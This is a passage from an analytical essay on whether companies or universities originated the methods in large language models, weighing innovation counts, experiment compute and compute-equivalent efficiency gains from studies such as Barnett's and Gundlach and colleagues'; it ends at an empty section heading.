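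Papers by mixed teams resembled those of the sector that led the team, and did not combine the strengths of both. When the first and last authors (usually the people who did most of the work and who supervised it) both came from companies, the papers had high impact and low novelty. Papers from teams led by academics had low impact and high novelty. Who leads a project seems to matter more than whether somebody from the other sector is on it, so studies that label teams only as "mixed" miss this difference.

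These results suggest that academics explore a wider range of combinations, while companies write papers that more people build on. The data on papers end in 2020, so they cannot show whether this held after ChatGPT was released.

### When the shift began

The Transformer makes 2017 a natural dividing line, but several of these trends started earlier. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a margin that surprised even specialists. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used this surprise to estimate how deep learning changed who publishes AI research. They gathered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 were on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing.

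Ahmed and Wahed used generalized synthetic control, which allows each conference to respond differently to trends that affect all of computer science. The more obvious method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at AI conferences after 2012 and subtracts the change at the others. It works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without deep learning, which they could not confirm.

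The model's expected number of papers from a given group at conference i in year t, without the 2012 shock, is α_i + η_t + βx_it + λ_i f_t. Here α_i is the conference's usual level, η_t is an effect common to all conferences that year, and x_it is the conference's total number of papers. The hidden trends are f_t, and λ_i is how strongly conference i follows them. The method estimates the trends from the 47 other conferences and uses the years before 2012 to estimate λ_i for each AI conference. It then projects the AI conferences' numbers forward. The estimated effect of the shock is the difference between the actual and projected numbers.

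Large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than projected. The world's top 50 universities published about 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Most of the growth for companies as a whole came from working with universities. They added about 41 joint papers per conference each year and only eight of their own. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers, the gain for large technology companies halved to 22.

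Two checks support the date. Treating 2009 as the year of the shock produced no significant effect before 2012, and applying the method to software-engineering conferences produced no significant effect either. The second check also makes it less likely that companies moved their researchers from software engineering to AI, which would have exaggerated the result.

The study is less convincing about the cause of the change, which Ahmed and Wahed attribute to unequal access to compute. Its design measures the effect of the whole deep-learning boom and can't isolate the part due to compute. AlexNet, the university innovation that set off the boom, also showed companies that neural networks could be commercially valuable. That would have given them good reason to hire AI researchers even if everyone had had plenty of chips.

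The effect was small from 2012 to 2014, became much clearer from 2016, and reached about 180 extra papers per conference for large technology companies in 2019. The Transformer paper appeared in June 2017, so it cannot have started this rise, though it may have helped to sustain it.

The other indicators also fit a gradual change. Besiroglu and colleagues found that company-only teams dominated large-scale training from 2017, but industry took that clear lead after years of academic decline. The benchmark figures compare only two periods, so they can't show whether or when the trend broke. If industry's involvement had started at 55% in 2013 and risen by 4.5 percentage points every year, it would have averaged about 62% for 2013–2016 and 91% for 2020–2022, the same as the published figures.

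Language processing is the area of machine learning most likely to have changed abruptly around 2017. Academic teams held the sentiment-analysis record most of the time before the Transformer was published that year, but within a few years they no longer held it at all. In 2018 Google released BERT, which other researchers quickly adopted. One benchmark is weak evidence, however, and confirming an abrupt change would require yearly figures for many language tasks. In machine learning as a whole, a shift towards industry had begun about five years before 2017, so a comparison of innovations before and after that year has to allow for it.

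## Counting the innovations inside large language models

Developers of large language models sometimes publish technical reports that name the methods they used, so researchers can count the innovations inside those models. Cottier and colleagues did this for ten models published before June 2023, and Barnett did it for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Google's lead in the 2023 count

Cottier and colleagues examined ten models, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's LLaMA. They left out GPT-4 because OpenAI had disclosed too little about it. They scored each of the 26 innovations from one to ten by counting the models that used it.

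| Company | Innovations | Adoptions | Adoptions per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

The remaining four innovations came from other companies, including DeepMind, which the study counted separately from Google. The last column shows adoptions per innovation, which is nearly the same for all three companies. Google leads because it has more innovations on the list, and its typical innovation was no more widely adopted than OpenAI's. Counting adoptions was a sensible attempt to measure practical influence, but here it adds little to a plain count of innovations.

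The adopters weren't independent of the inventors either. Google and DeepMind, which had the same parent company, built four of the ten models, and Meta built two. OpenAI built none, so other organizations made all 19 adoptions of its innovations. Its score is therefore arguably more impressive than its distance behind Google suggests.

The list also depends heavily on one person. Noam Shazeer, who worked at Google for most of this period, wrote or co-wrote the papers behind nine of Google's 14 entries. Five of the nine come from the Transformer paper and the 2018 paper on generating Wikipedia articles. He was the first or only author of the papers behind the other four, which include SwiGLU (a small change to the layers between attention steps that most current models use) and a memory-saving optimizer called Adafactor. Google gave him plenty of compute, so we can't tell from his record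 whether compute or his own ability mattered more. But a table of companies may partly reflect where a few unusually productive people happened to work.

The published list leaves out purely academic methods, so none of this measures universities' contribution. LLaMA, one of the ten models, used at least three such methods: the AdamW optimizer, RMSNorm, and byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens.

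### Seven university entries out of 36

Barnett's list includes both sectors. Going through its appendix row by row gives 29 entries from industry and seven from academia, so universities have 19% of the total. These are the seven:

- Warp specialization (2014) gives groups of threads on a GPU different jobs, so that some fetch data while others calculate.
- Byte-pair encoding (2015) builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most common neighbouring symbols. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", which may later join with "e".
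- AdamW (2017) is a version of Adam that shrinks the model's parameters in a separate step from the main update.
- RMSNorm (2019) is the simplified form of layer normalization.
- FlashAttention (2022) speeds up attention by moving less data.
- Context parallelism (2023) spreads a long text over many chips.
- Annealing on high-quality data (2024) saves especially good text for the end of training.

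Three of the four entries from 2017 or earlier came from universities (the exception is the Transformer), compared with only four of the 32 from 2018 on. If the seven university entries were distributed at random among the 36, three or more would be among the four oldest only about 2% of the time, so the difference probably isn't just luck.

The list could still be misleading about the size of the change. It includes an old method only if developers still used and cited it in 2024. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter, is missing because everyone takes it for granted, even though modern models depend on it. The recent entries haven't had to stay in use for as long, and developers may drop some of them within a few years. Four old entries are also too few to estimate what universities contributed before 2018.

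The recent entries are more informative, and they vary by type of work.

| Category | Entries | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 1 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 2 |
| Efficiency of each training step | 7 | 2 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 |
| Distributed training | 9 | 1 |
| Training methods | 6 | 1 |

Distributed training is the largest category, and it is where companies have the most obvious advantage. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few whole layers and passes its results to the next chip. Engineers also often have many chips train copies of one model on different data. ZeRO, a method from Microsoft, splits the optimizer's records among these chips so that they don't all store the same ones. People usually run into these problems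 when they own a large cluster, and they need one to test their solutions.

Excluding this category barely changes industry's lead, as universities have only six of the remaining 27 entries, or 22%. It is more surprising that universities have only one of the eight architecture entries, since researchers can test many architectural ideas on small models.

The share of entries from universities is slightly higher for Llama 3, at six of 24 (25%), than for DeepSeek-V3, at three of 17 (18%). Five entries appear in both models, and three of those came from companies.

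### Experiment compute in each sector

To estimate experiment compute, Barnett added up the training compute of every model trained for the original paper, asking some researchers for their figures. Nine of the 36 entries used negligible compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Companies produced eight of the nine.

Among the other 27 entries, the median is about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for universities and 1.0 × 10²² FLOP for companies, or about 27 times as much. A machine with eight H100 chips running at 40% of its top speed would finish the typical university project's experiments in about a day and a half and the typical company project's in about five weeks, so a university group with one such machine could have run either.

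The age of the entries does not explain this gap, even though experiments have grown every year and the university entries are slightly older on average. The company median was about 30 times the university median before 2022 and has been about 80 times since then. Each period has only three university entries, so the exact ratios mean very little, but the gap shows no sign of disappearing.

Companies produced 11 of the 12 entries that used more than 10²² FLOP. The exception, annealing on high-quality data, came from DataComp-LM, a project whose dozens of authors included people at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Classifying the project as mixed rather than academic would be at least as reasonable, and would leave universities with no entry above 10²¹ FLOP.

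Barnett used the same figures to estimate how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips would probably not slow it much in rival countries.

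The estimate for GPT-2's compute is fairly informative, but the one for eight H100s is much weaker. Thirteen of the 36 entries have no hardware figure, and 12 of those 13 came from companies. The 13 include ten of the 12 entries that used the most FLOP. These high-compute innovations are the most likely to have needed more than eight chips, so leaving them out makes the eight-chip limit look less restrictive than it would have been. Both estimates also have the limitations of any reported compute figures, and they leave out later tests at larger scale, as Barnett acknowledges.

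The combined speed of the hardware used for each innovation grew about 2.1-fold a year, while the speed that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. If this growth continues, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to need hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s. Few universities could provide that much computing power.

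### How much the total depends on the choices

Seven out of 36 is a small count, so a few decisions about the list could change it. The table shows the effect of several reasonable decisions, using data from the same appendix.

| Change to the list | Entries | From universities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Merge the two pairs of near-duplicates | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| Drop the five methods DeepSeek developed itself | 31 | 7 | 23% |
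| Also drop the four that Meta developed for its own models | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Merge all close variants, drop nothing | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Merge all close variants and drop all nine in-house methods | 22 | 7 | 32% |

The near-duplicates are multi-token prediction and fill-in-the-middle training, which are each listed twice. "Close variants" also covers three methods for training or running models with 8-bit numbers, three versions of pipeline parallelism, ZeRO and two methods derived from it, and rotary position embedding with a later adjustment by Meta. Barnett labels every entry in these groups industry, so merging any group raises the universities' share.

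Merging innovations can also lower the universities' count. About five months before FlashAttention appeared, Google researchers published a version of attention that avoids storing the full table of weights. Counting the two as one innovation would give Google the credit and leave universities with six of 26. I would count them separately because FlashAttention's main benefit was speed.

Excluding in-house methods from the count corrects for developers' habit of citing their own colleagues, but it overcorrects because some of those methods are very good. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, compresses the information that a model stores about earlier tokens. Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, adopted it for its model Kimi K2, which suggests that the method belongs in the count even though DeepSeek used it first.

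Universities get less than a third of the entries even if every correction goes in their favour, so the finding that companies originated most of the recorded methods in these two models is fairly solid. The list is not enough to determine whether universities' share was a fifth or a third.

### Companies outside the compute-rich labs

The industry total includes four companies that could never have trained a model like Llama 3. Zhuiyi Technology invented rotary embedding, and Graphcore, a British chip designer, produced one of the 8-bit methods. ServiceNow, a business-software company, and Sea AI Lab in Singapore each produced a version of pipeline parallelism. Without these four, compute-rich companies account for at most 25 of the 36 entries, or 69%, compared with 81% for industry as a whole.

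DeepSeek is harder to classify because it had far more chips than any university group, but DeepSeek-V3 took only about a tenth of the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model. Without DeepSeek's five entries, the compute-rich labs have 20, or 56%, all from Google (including DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Counting one of the 20 entries, LLM.int8(), as a mixed project leaves 19, or 53%.

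Both "industry invented four-fifths of these methods" and "the labs with the most compute invented about half" are defensible summaries of the same 36 rows. The second is more relevant to whether discovery needs compute, but it is a much weaker claim.

The distributed-training entries suggest that access to chips shapes what people contribute, even among companies. ServiceNow and Sea AI Lab used the slowest hardware of the nine, equal to about eight and five H100s respectively. Nvidia and its collaborators used the fastest, equal to nearly 480, for a system that combined three kinds of parallelism. The two smaller organizations improved the schedule by which chips take turns in a pipeline, which one can test on a modest number of machines. A leading developer still cited their work.

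### New methods in DeepSeek-V4

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer pair of models whose parameters anyone can download. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses only 49 billion on each token. Many of its layers contain 384 small networks, called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token.

DeepSeek kept many of the methods on Barnett's list, including rotary embedding, RMSNorm, AdamW and ZeRO. The next table covers methods not on that list that DeepSeek credits to an earlier publication, excluding general software tools. The last column adds two other open models from 2025, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

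| Method | First paper (year as cited) | Sector | Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Google, 2019 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Hash routing | Meta, 2021 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance, 2025 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek, 2026 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
| DeepSeek sparse attention | DeepSeek, 2025 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
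| Attention sinks | MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Meta and Nvidia, 2024 | Mixed | DeepSeek-V4, gpt-oss |
| Muon optimizer | Keller Jordan and others, 2024 | Open-source community | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 |
| Packing documents to avoid cutting them | Amazon, 2024 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Clamped SwiGLU | OpenAI, 2025 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4, gpt-oss |
| Group relative policy optimization (post-training) | DeepSeek, 2024 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
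| On-policy distillation (post-training) | Tsinghua and Microsoft, 2024 | Mixed | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Quantization-aware training (post-training) | Google, 2018 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4 |
| 4-bit number format (post-training) | Microsoft and chip companies, 2023 | Industry | DeepSeek-V4, gpt-oss |

Ten of the 13 came from industry, including three from DeepSeek itself. Two came from mixed teams, one from the open-source community, and none from a university working alone.

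I wouldn't read much into that zero, because it reflects one developer's choice of methods and a slightly wider counting rule would change it. Barnett included work that had only inspired a model's designers. DeepSeek cites two such papers as influences on how it hides the delay when chips exchange data, one from Cornell University and the other from ByteDance. Still, nothing in the new methods suggests that universities have regained ground since 2024.

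Hyper-connections are an example of how large companies can build on each other's work. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, giving x + F(x). ByteDance's version keeps several parallel copies of the signal, and DeepSeek uses four. If X is the set of copies, the next layer receives BX + C·F(AX). A blends the copies into a single input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the copies with each other.

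*DeepSeek-V4* reports that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked. This might happen because B enlarges the signal at each layer. An increase of 10% each time would make the signal grow more than 300-fold over 61 layers. DeepSeek solved this by requiring that the numbers in B are never negative and that every row and column adds up to one, which stops the mixing from enlarging the signal. A team that worked only with shallow models might never have noticed the problem.

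Attention sinks are simpler and came from a mixed team. The weights in ordinary attention must add up to one, so the model has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. A sink adds a number to the denominator of each weight. If the terms for the real tokens add up to 1 and the sink contributes 9, the real tokens together receive only a tenth of the attention.

Muon is the only entry from the open-source community. It adjusts the whole table of updates for a layer together, while AdamW treats each parameter separately. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from an American start-up, cites a post on Keller Jordan's personal website as the source of Muon, so a count based on conference papers could easily miss it. DeepSeek used Muon for most of its models' parameters. Following a 2025 paper, it also shrank the parameters slightly at each step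 and rescaled the updates so that settings chosen for AdamW would still work. That paper came from Moonshot AI, so giving credit for the first large-scale success would move the only community entry to industry.

Adoption also doesn't prove that Muon is better for every purpose. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested it for training models to carry out multi-step tasks. Muon did better than AdamW in some settings, but tuning AdamW narrowed the gap, and changing how Muon scaled its updates removed the gain.

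### Post-training

Neither count covers post-training well. Barnett left it out, and Cottier and colleagues included only a few post-training methods, such as instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses.

The DeepSeek-V4 table has four post-training methods, of which group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best known. Reinforcement learning depends on whether an answer scored better or worse than expected, and a common approach is to train a second model to predict the expected score. GRPO avoids training a second model by having the language model answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers get +1 and the bad ones get −1.

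DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then combined more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers, and training pushes its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. Training minimizes Σ wᵢ D(π‖πᵢ), where π is the final model, πᵢ is specialist i, wᵢ is its weight, and D measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. *DeepSeek-V4* cites two sources for the technique, the paper from Tsinghua and Microsoft and a 2025 piece from Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up. DeepSeek's own contribution was mostly engineering. It compared predictions over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, while earlier work had used an estimate based on one token at a time, which took less computation but was noisier.

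Universities would have had a larger share of the list if the count had used a different model. Meta's post-training of Llama 3 used direct preference optimization, a method from Stanford for learning from people's choices between two answers. Adding just that method to Barnett's list would give universities eight of 37 entries. Universities may well have contributed more to post-training than DeepSeek's choices suggest, but finding out would require a count across many developers.

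These totals count every entry equally, although the entries clearly differ in importance. Hash routing, which assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, has its own row, as Muon does, even though DeepSeek-V4 uses it in only three layers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured innovations whose benefit stayed about the same at every scale, and found that a handful approached or exceeded a twofold gain while most gave less than 1.5-fold.

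## Weighing innovations by how much they improved efficiency

Replacing ordinary layer normalization with RMSNorm made a small test model about 9% more efficient to train. By one estimate, the Transformer had cut the compute needed for a given result several hundredfold by 2023. Ten refinements of 9% each would together improve efficiency by a factor of only about 2.4, but counting innovations equally would give their inventors ten times as much credit as the inventors of the Transformer.

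### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual way to weight an innovation is by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain. For example, if the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, then f(10²¹) = 4.

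The gain can change with the compute level C, in which case the innovation is scale-dependent. If the old method needs 10²³ FLOP for a better result and the new one needs only 10²², the gain at that level is 10. A single gain figure for a scale-dependent innovation means little without its compute level.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on which older method is used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives the example of developers who train larger mixture-of-experts Transformers every year without changing the method. Compared with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading step-by-step design before the Transformer), the developers' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens with scale. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so by that comparison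 the growth is zero.

### The total gain from 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the combined gain from all innovations without trying to identify them. They gathered test results for 231 language models on three standard collections of text and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its number of parameters, amount of training data and date. In the equation, a newer model counts as having more parameters and data than it really has, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

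That total is very uncertain. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, and at 22 months the total would be under 40. The developers with the most compute also probably had better methods than others training models on the same date, but the equation assumes that everyone's methods were equally good. Epoch AI reports an argument that correcting for this could reduce the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

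The bigger problem for assigning credit is that the preferred equation gives an innovation the same gain at every scale, so any growth in the Transformer's advantage with scale would show up as new discoveries. Ho and colleagues also tried versions that let the gain change with scale. These fitted the data almost as well, so the historical record alone can't rule out such growth.

### Splitting the gain between innovations

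Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older one and measuring how much efficiency fell. Rotary embedding improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44 over the Transformer's original way of marking word order, and SwiGLU by a factor of 1.17 over its predecessor. Normalizing before each block instead of after it gave a factor of 1.87. AdamW gave a factor of 1.67 over the simplest optimizer, but almost no gain over Adam. Changing how the size of the training steps falls over time made less than 5% difference.

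Multiplying the separate gains from four of these changes gives 3.55, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33. Another way of measuring the same runs gives 2.7, so the combined figure is uncertain. The researchers compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T. Testing changes this way therefore exaggerates how much each one contributed.

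They next trained LSTMs and Transformers at sizes up to 29 million parameters and fitted the equation L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α) to each design's loss. The 1.9 is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α, which determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The two Transformers therefore improve with compute at similar rates, both clearly faster than the LSTM.

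When the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer reach the same loss, the Transformer's efficiency gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.089), or about C^0.25, where C is compute. The gain becomes about 1.8 times larger with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers take as the leading compute budget of 2023, the gain is 352-fold.

The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed their advice would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work in 2022 found that the two should grow at similar rates. In the version of its formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the same increase in compute calls for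 a model about 2.8 times larger and about 3.5 times as much data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change by formula, without training any models. It was 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget. The second figure is within the two- to fourfold range that Ho and colleagues calculated separately.

Everything else they included gave a combined gain of 2.6, close to the product of 1.33 for the four small changes and the figure of 2 they took from other studies for mixture-of-experts models.

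Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms, which gives two successive tenfold gains equal shares. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the Transformer's is 352-fold, so its share is log 352 / log 3,360, or about 72%.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm | First published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% | Google |
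| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% | DeepMind |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% | Several sectors |

Two papers from Google and DeepMind therefore get about 88% of the credit. This assumes that the publication that introduced a method gets all the credit for it and that earlier academic work on attention gets none. Companies also account for much of the last row. Google researchers did most to bring mixture-of-experts designs into language models, and without that gain only about 4% of the total remains for universities and everyone else. By comparison, universities alone had 19% of the entries in Barnett's plain count.

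Universities do badly on this measure because the seven innovations Barnett's list attributes to them add little or nothing to it. FlashAttention, warp specialization and context parallelism save time or memory but don't reduce FLOP, so their gain is 1 by definition. RMSNorm's gain is 1.09 and AdamW's is close to 1. Gundlach and colleagues excluded the other two, byte-pair encoding and annealing on high-quality data, because loss is a poor way to compare models that split text differently or learn from different data. Even if all seven innovations had been twice as good, the result would have changed little.

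### How well the result holds up

The largest models in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extending a straight line by five orders of magnitude. That extension accounts for about half of the Transformer's share (a factor of about 18, multiplying a similar factor within the range of the experiments). Epoch AI called an earlier version of the calculation a heroic extrapolation and noted that the dependence on scale might change with scale.

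Small errors in the slopes can greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without keeping that loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might also have narrowed the gap.

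The shares of credit vary much less than the total gain. If only the Transformer's gain changes, the two company papers get 85% of the credit when the total is 485 and 91% when it is 35,860. Even with a total of 17, they get about 66%. If the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues is correct, a further factor of 6.5 would have no known source. The two papers would then get 72% of the credit, and 19% would be unexplained. The conclusion that two industry papers account for most of the measured gain therefore doesn't depend on an accurate extrapolation.

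How strongly this result favors industry depends on whether the count starts before the Transformer. From 2018 on, the remaining innovations multiply to an efficiency gain of less than tenfold. Chinchilla accounts for 58% of the credit, and mixture-of-experts models account for most of the rest. Industry still dominates, but its lead since 2018 comes from modest improvements, and including a few omitted methods could reduce it substantially.

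Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, took most of their estimates from the papers that introduced each method. They estimated that the Transformer improved efficiency 20- to 50-fold, based on its original translation tests, in which the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and one earlier system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The 50-fold figure is probably too high because it comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which combines several models and so uses much more compute. They also credited mixture-of-experts models with a 7- to 11-fold gain, far above the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues used. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which differed in many other ways.

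Their remaining estimates were 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention (in which each token attends to only some of the others), 1.7 for rotary embedding and 1.67 for layer normalization. When all the figures are multiplied together and the University of Toronto gets full credit for layer normalization, universities account for only 6% or 7% of the total. So the result doesn't come only from the LSTM experiments.

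Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on two small versions of GPT-2. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

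They classed the first three methods as independent of compute and the last two as dependent on it. The last two do better in the larger model but still don't beat the baseline. Layer normalization and rotary embedding lose much of their advantage in the larger model, which is some evidence against the idea that they help equally at every scale. The tests used only two model sizes and a fixed 50,000 training steps, so they can't establish how any of these methods behaves in a model thousands of times larger.

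### Time saved instead of arithmetic

FlashAttention has a gain of 1, but it cut the training time of the larger model in these tests from 484 minutes to 320, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it usually speeds up training two to four times. If a speed-up counts the same as a compute saving of equal size, this one university-led method raises universities' share of the credit from 6% or 7% to between 12% and 21%, based on their figures.

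Properly counting work on systems would also give companies more credit, since they originated eight of the nine distributed-training methods on Barnett's list. These methods are hard to weight because nobody could train a very large model without one, so there is no older method to compare them with. Later improvements, such as better pipeline schedules, produce speed-ups that could be measured, but neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Sanderson and colleagues included them.

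*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author says they have no experience of training language models, roughly estimates how much this sort of work matters. It starts from nanochat, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay breaks this roughly 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software optimized for particular chips. Excluding hardware, optimization would account for about 20% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and data for 45%. These are guesses, but they suggest that the methods missing from the Gundlach calculation contribute too much to ignore.

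### Better data

Data may be the most serious omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data with those from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2. The earliest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to recognize useful pages. They trained models on every combination of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

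Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, but their own figures suggest a large overlap. If the 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. The measured combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Improving the data first therefore leaves a 1.25-fold gain for recipes, while improving the recipes first leaves about a 4-fold gain for data. Data gets more than half of the credit either way, but its share is 92% if data is improved first and 52% if recipes are.

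Patel and Han's result doesn't directly conflict with the Gundlach result, because they started in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard. Their result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can absorb far more, and strict filtering might leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages many times. Patel and Han add that much research on architecture made larger training runs possible, a benefit their measure doesn't capture.

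In the public record, giving more weight to data would shift credit towards universities and open-source communities. DataComp-LM, the mostly academic project behind one of Barnett's university entries, claimed a tenfold gain for its dataset, although most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. The open-source group EleutherAI made the Pile, another of the datasets that Patel and Han used. The Pile did worse than the 2019 text in their tests, probably because the questions had little to do with the legal opinions, patents and computer code it contains.

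The data that companies keep private points the other way. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay from June 2026, describes companies paying hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to learn. Part of the credit for this data should arguably go to specialist suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, which are companies but not compute-rich labs. Synthetic data further complicates the accounting. When a large model writes text to train a smaller one, the smaller model looks very efficient because nobody counts the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of its training compute, a figure that excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

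### Progress since 2023

The Gundlach calculation ends in 2023, just before developers began to put much more effort into post-training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a private test set. It also noted that training a model to reason step by step greatly improves what the model can do but does not reduce this loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Changes in how OpenAI splits text into tokens might explain part of this, but a measure based only on loss would apparently miss nearly everything that made GPT-5.2 more capable than GPT-4.

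Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics questions as they would have from ten times the training compute. The estimate leaves out the extra compute these models use each time they answer, and the gain would presumably be smaller on tasks that need little reasoning. Including reasoning would raise industry's share of the credit, because OpenAI released the first of these models and DeepSeek published the training method GRPO. Other post-training methods typically have estimated gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute each. Some of the credit for those would go to universities, for example to Stanford for direct preference optimization.

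The table adds three of the missing items to the total of 3,360. It treats FlashAttention's time saving as a compute saving and assumes the new gains multiply fully with the old ones.

| Addition | Assumed gain | Its share of the new total | Share left for the Transformer and Chinchilla | Credit moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 3 to 10 | 12% to 22% | 78% to 69% | Universities and mixed teams |
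| FlashAttention | 2 to 4 | 8% to 15% | 81% to 75% | Universities |
| Reasoning training | 10 | 22% | 69% | Companies |
| All three | 60 to 400 | 34% to 42% | 59% to 51% | Universities and mixed teams |

With all three added, the data work and FlashAttention together get 15% to 26% of the credit, and companies keep most of the rest. That is far above the 4% or less in the original calculation and much closer to the plain count. The exact percentages matter little, because the gains certainly overlap and the list is still incomplete. But the very low original figure for universities mostly reflects which kinds of innovation Gundlach and colleagues measured, and industry still has a majority of the credit after all of these changes.

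### Who benefits and who discovers

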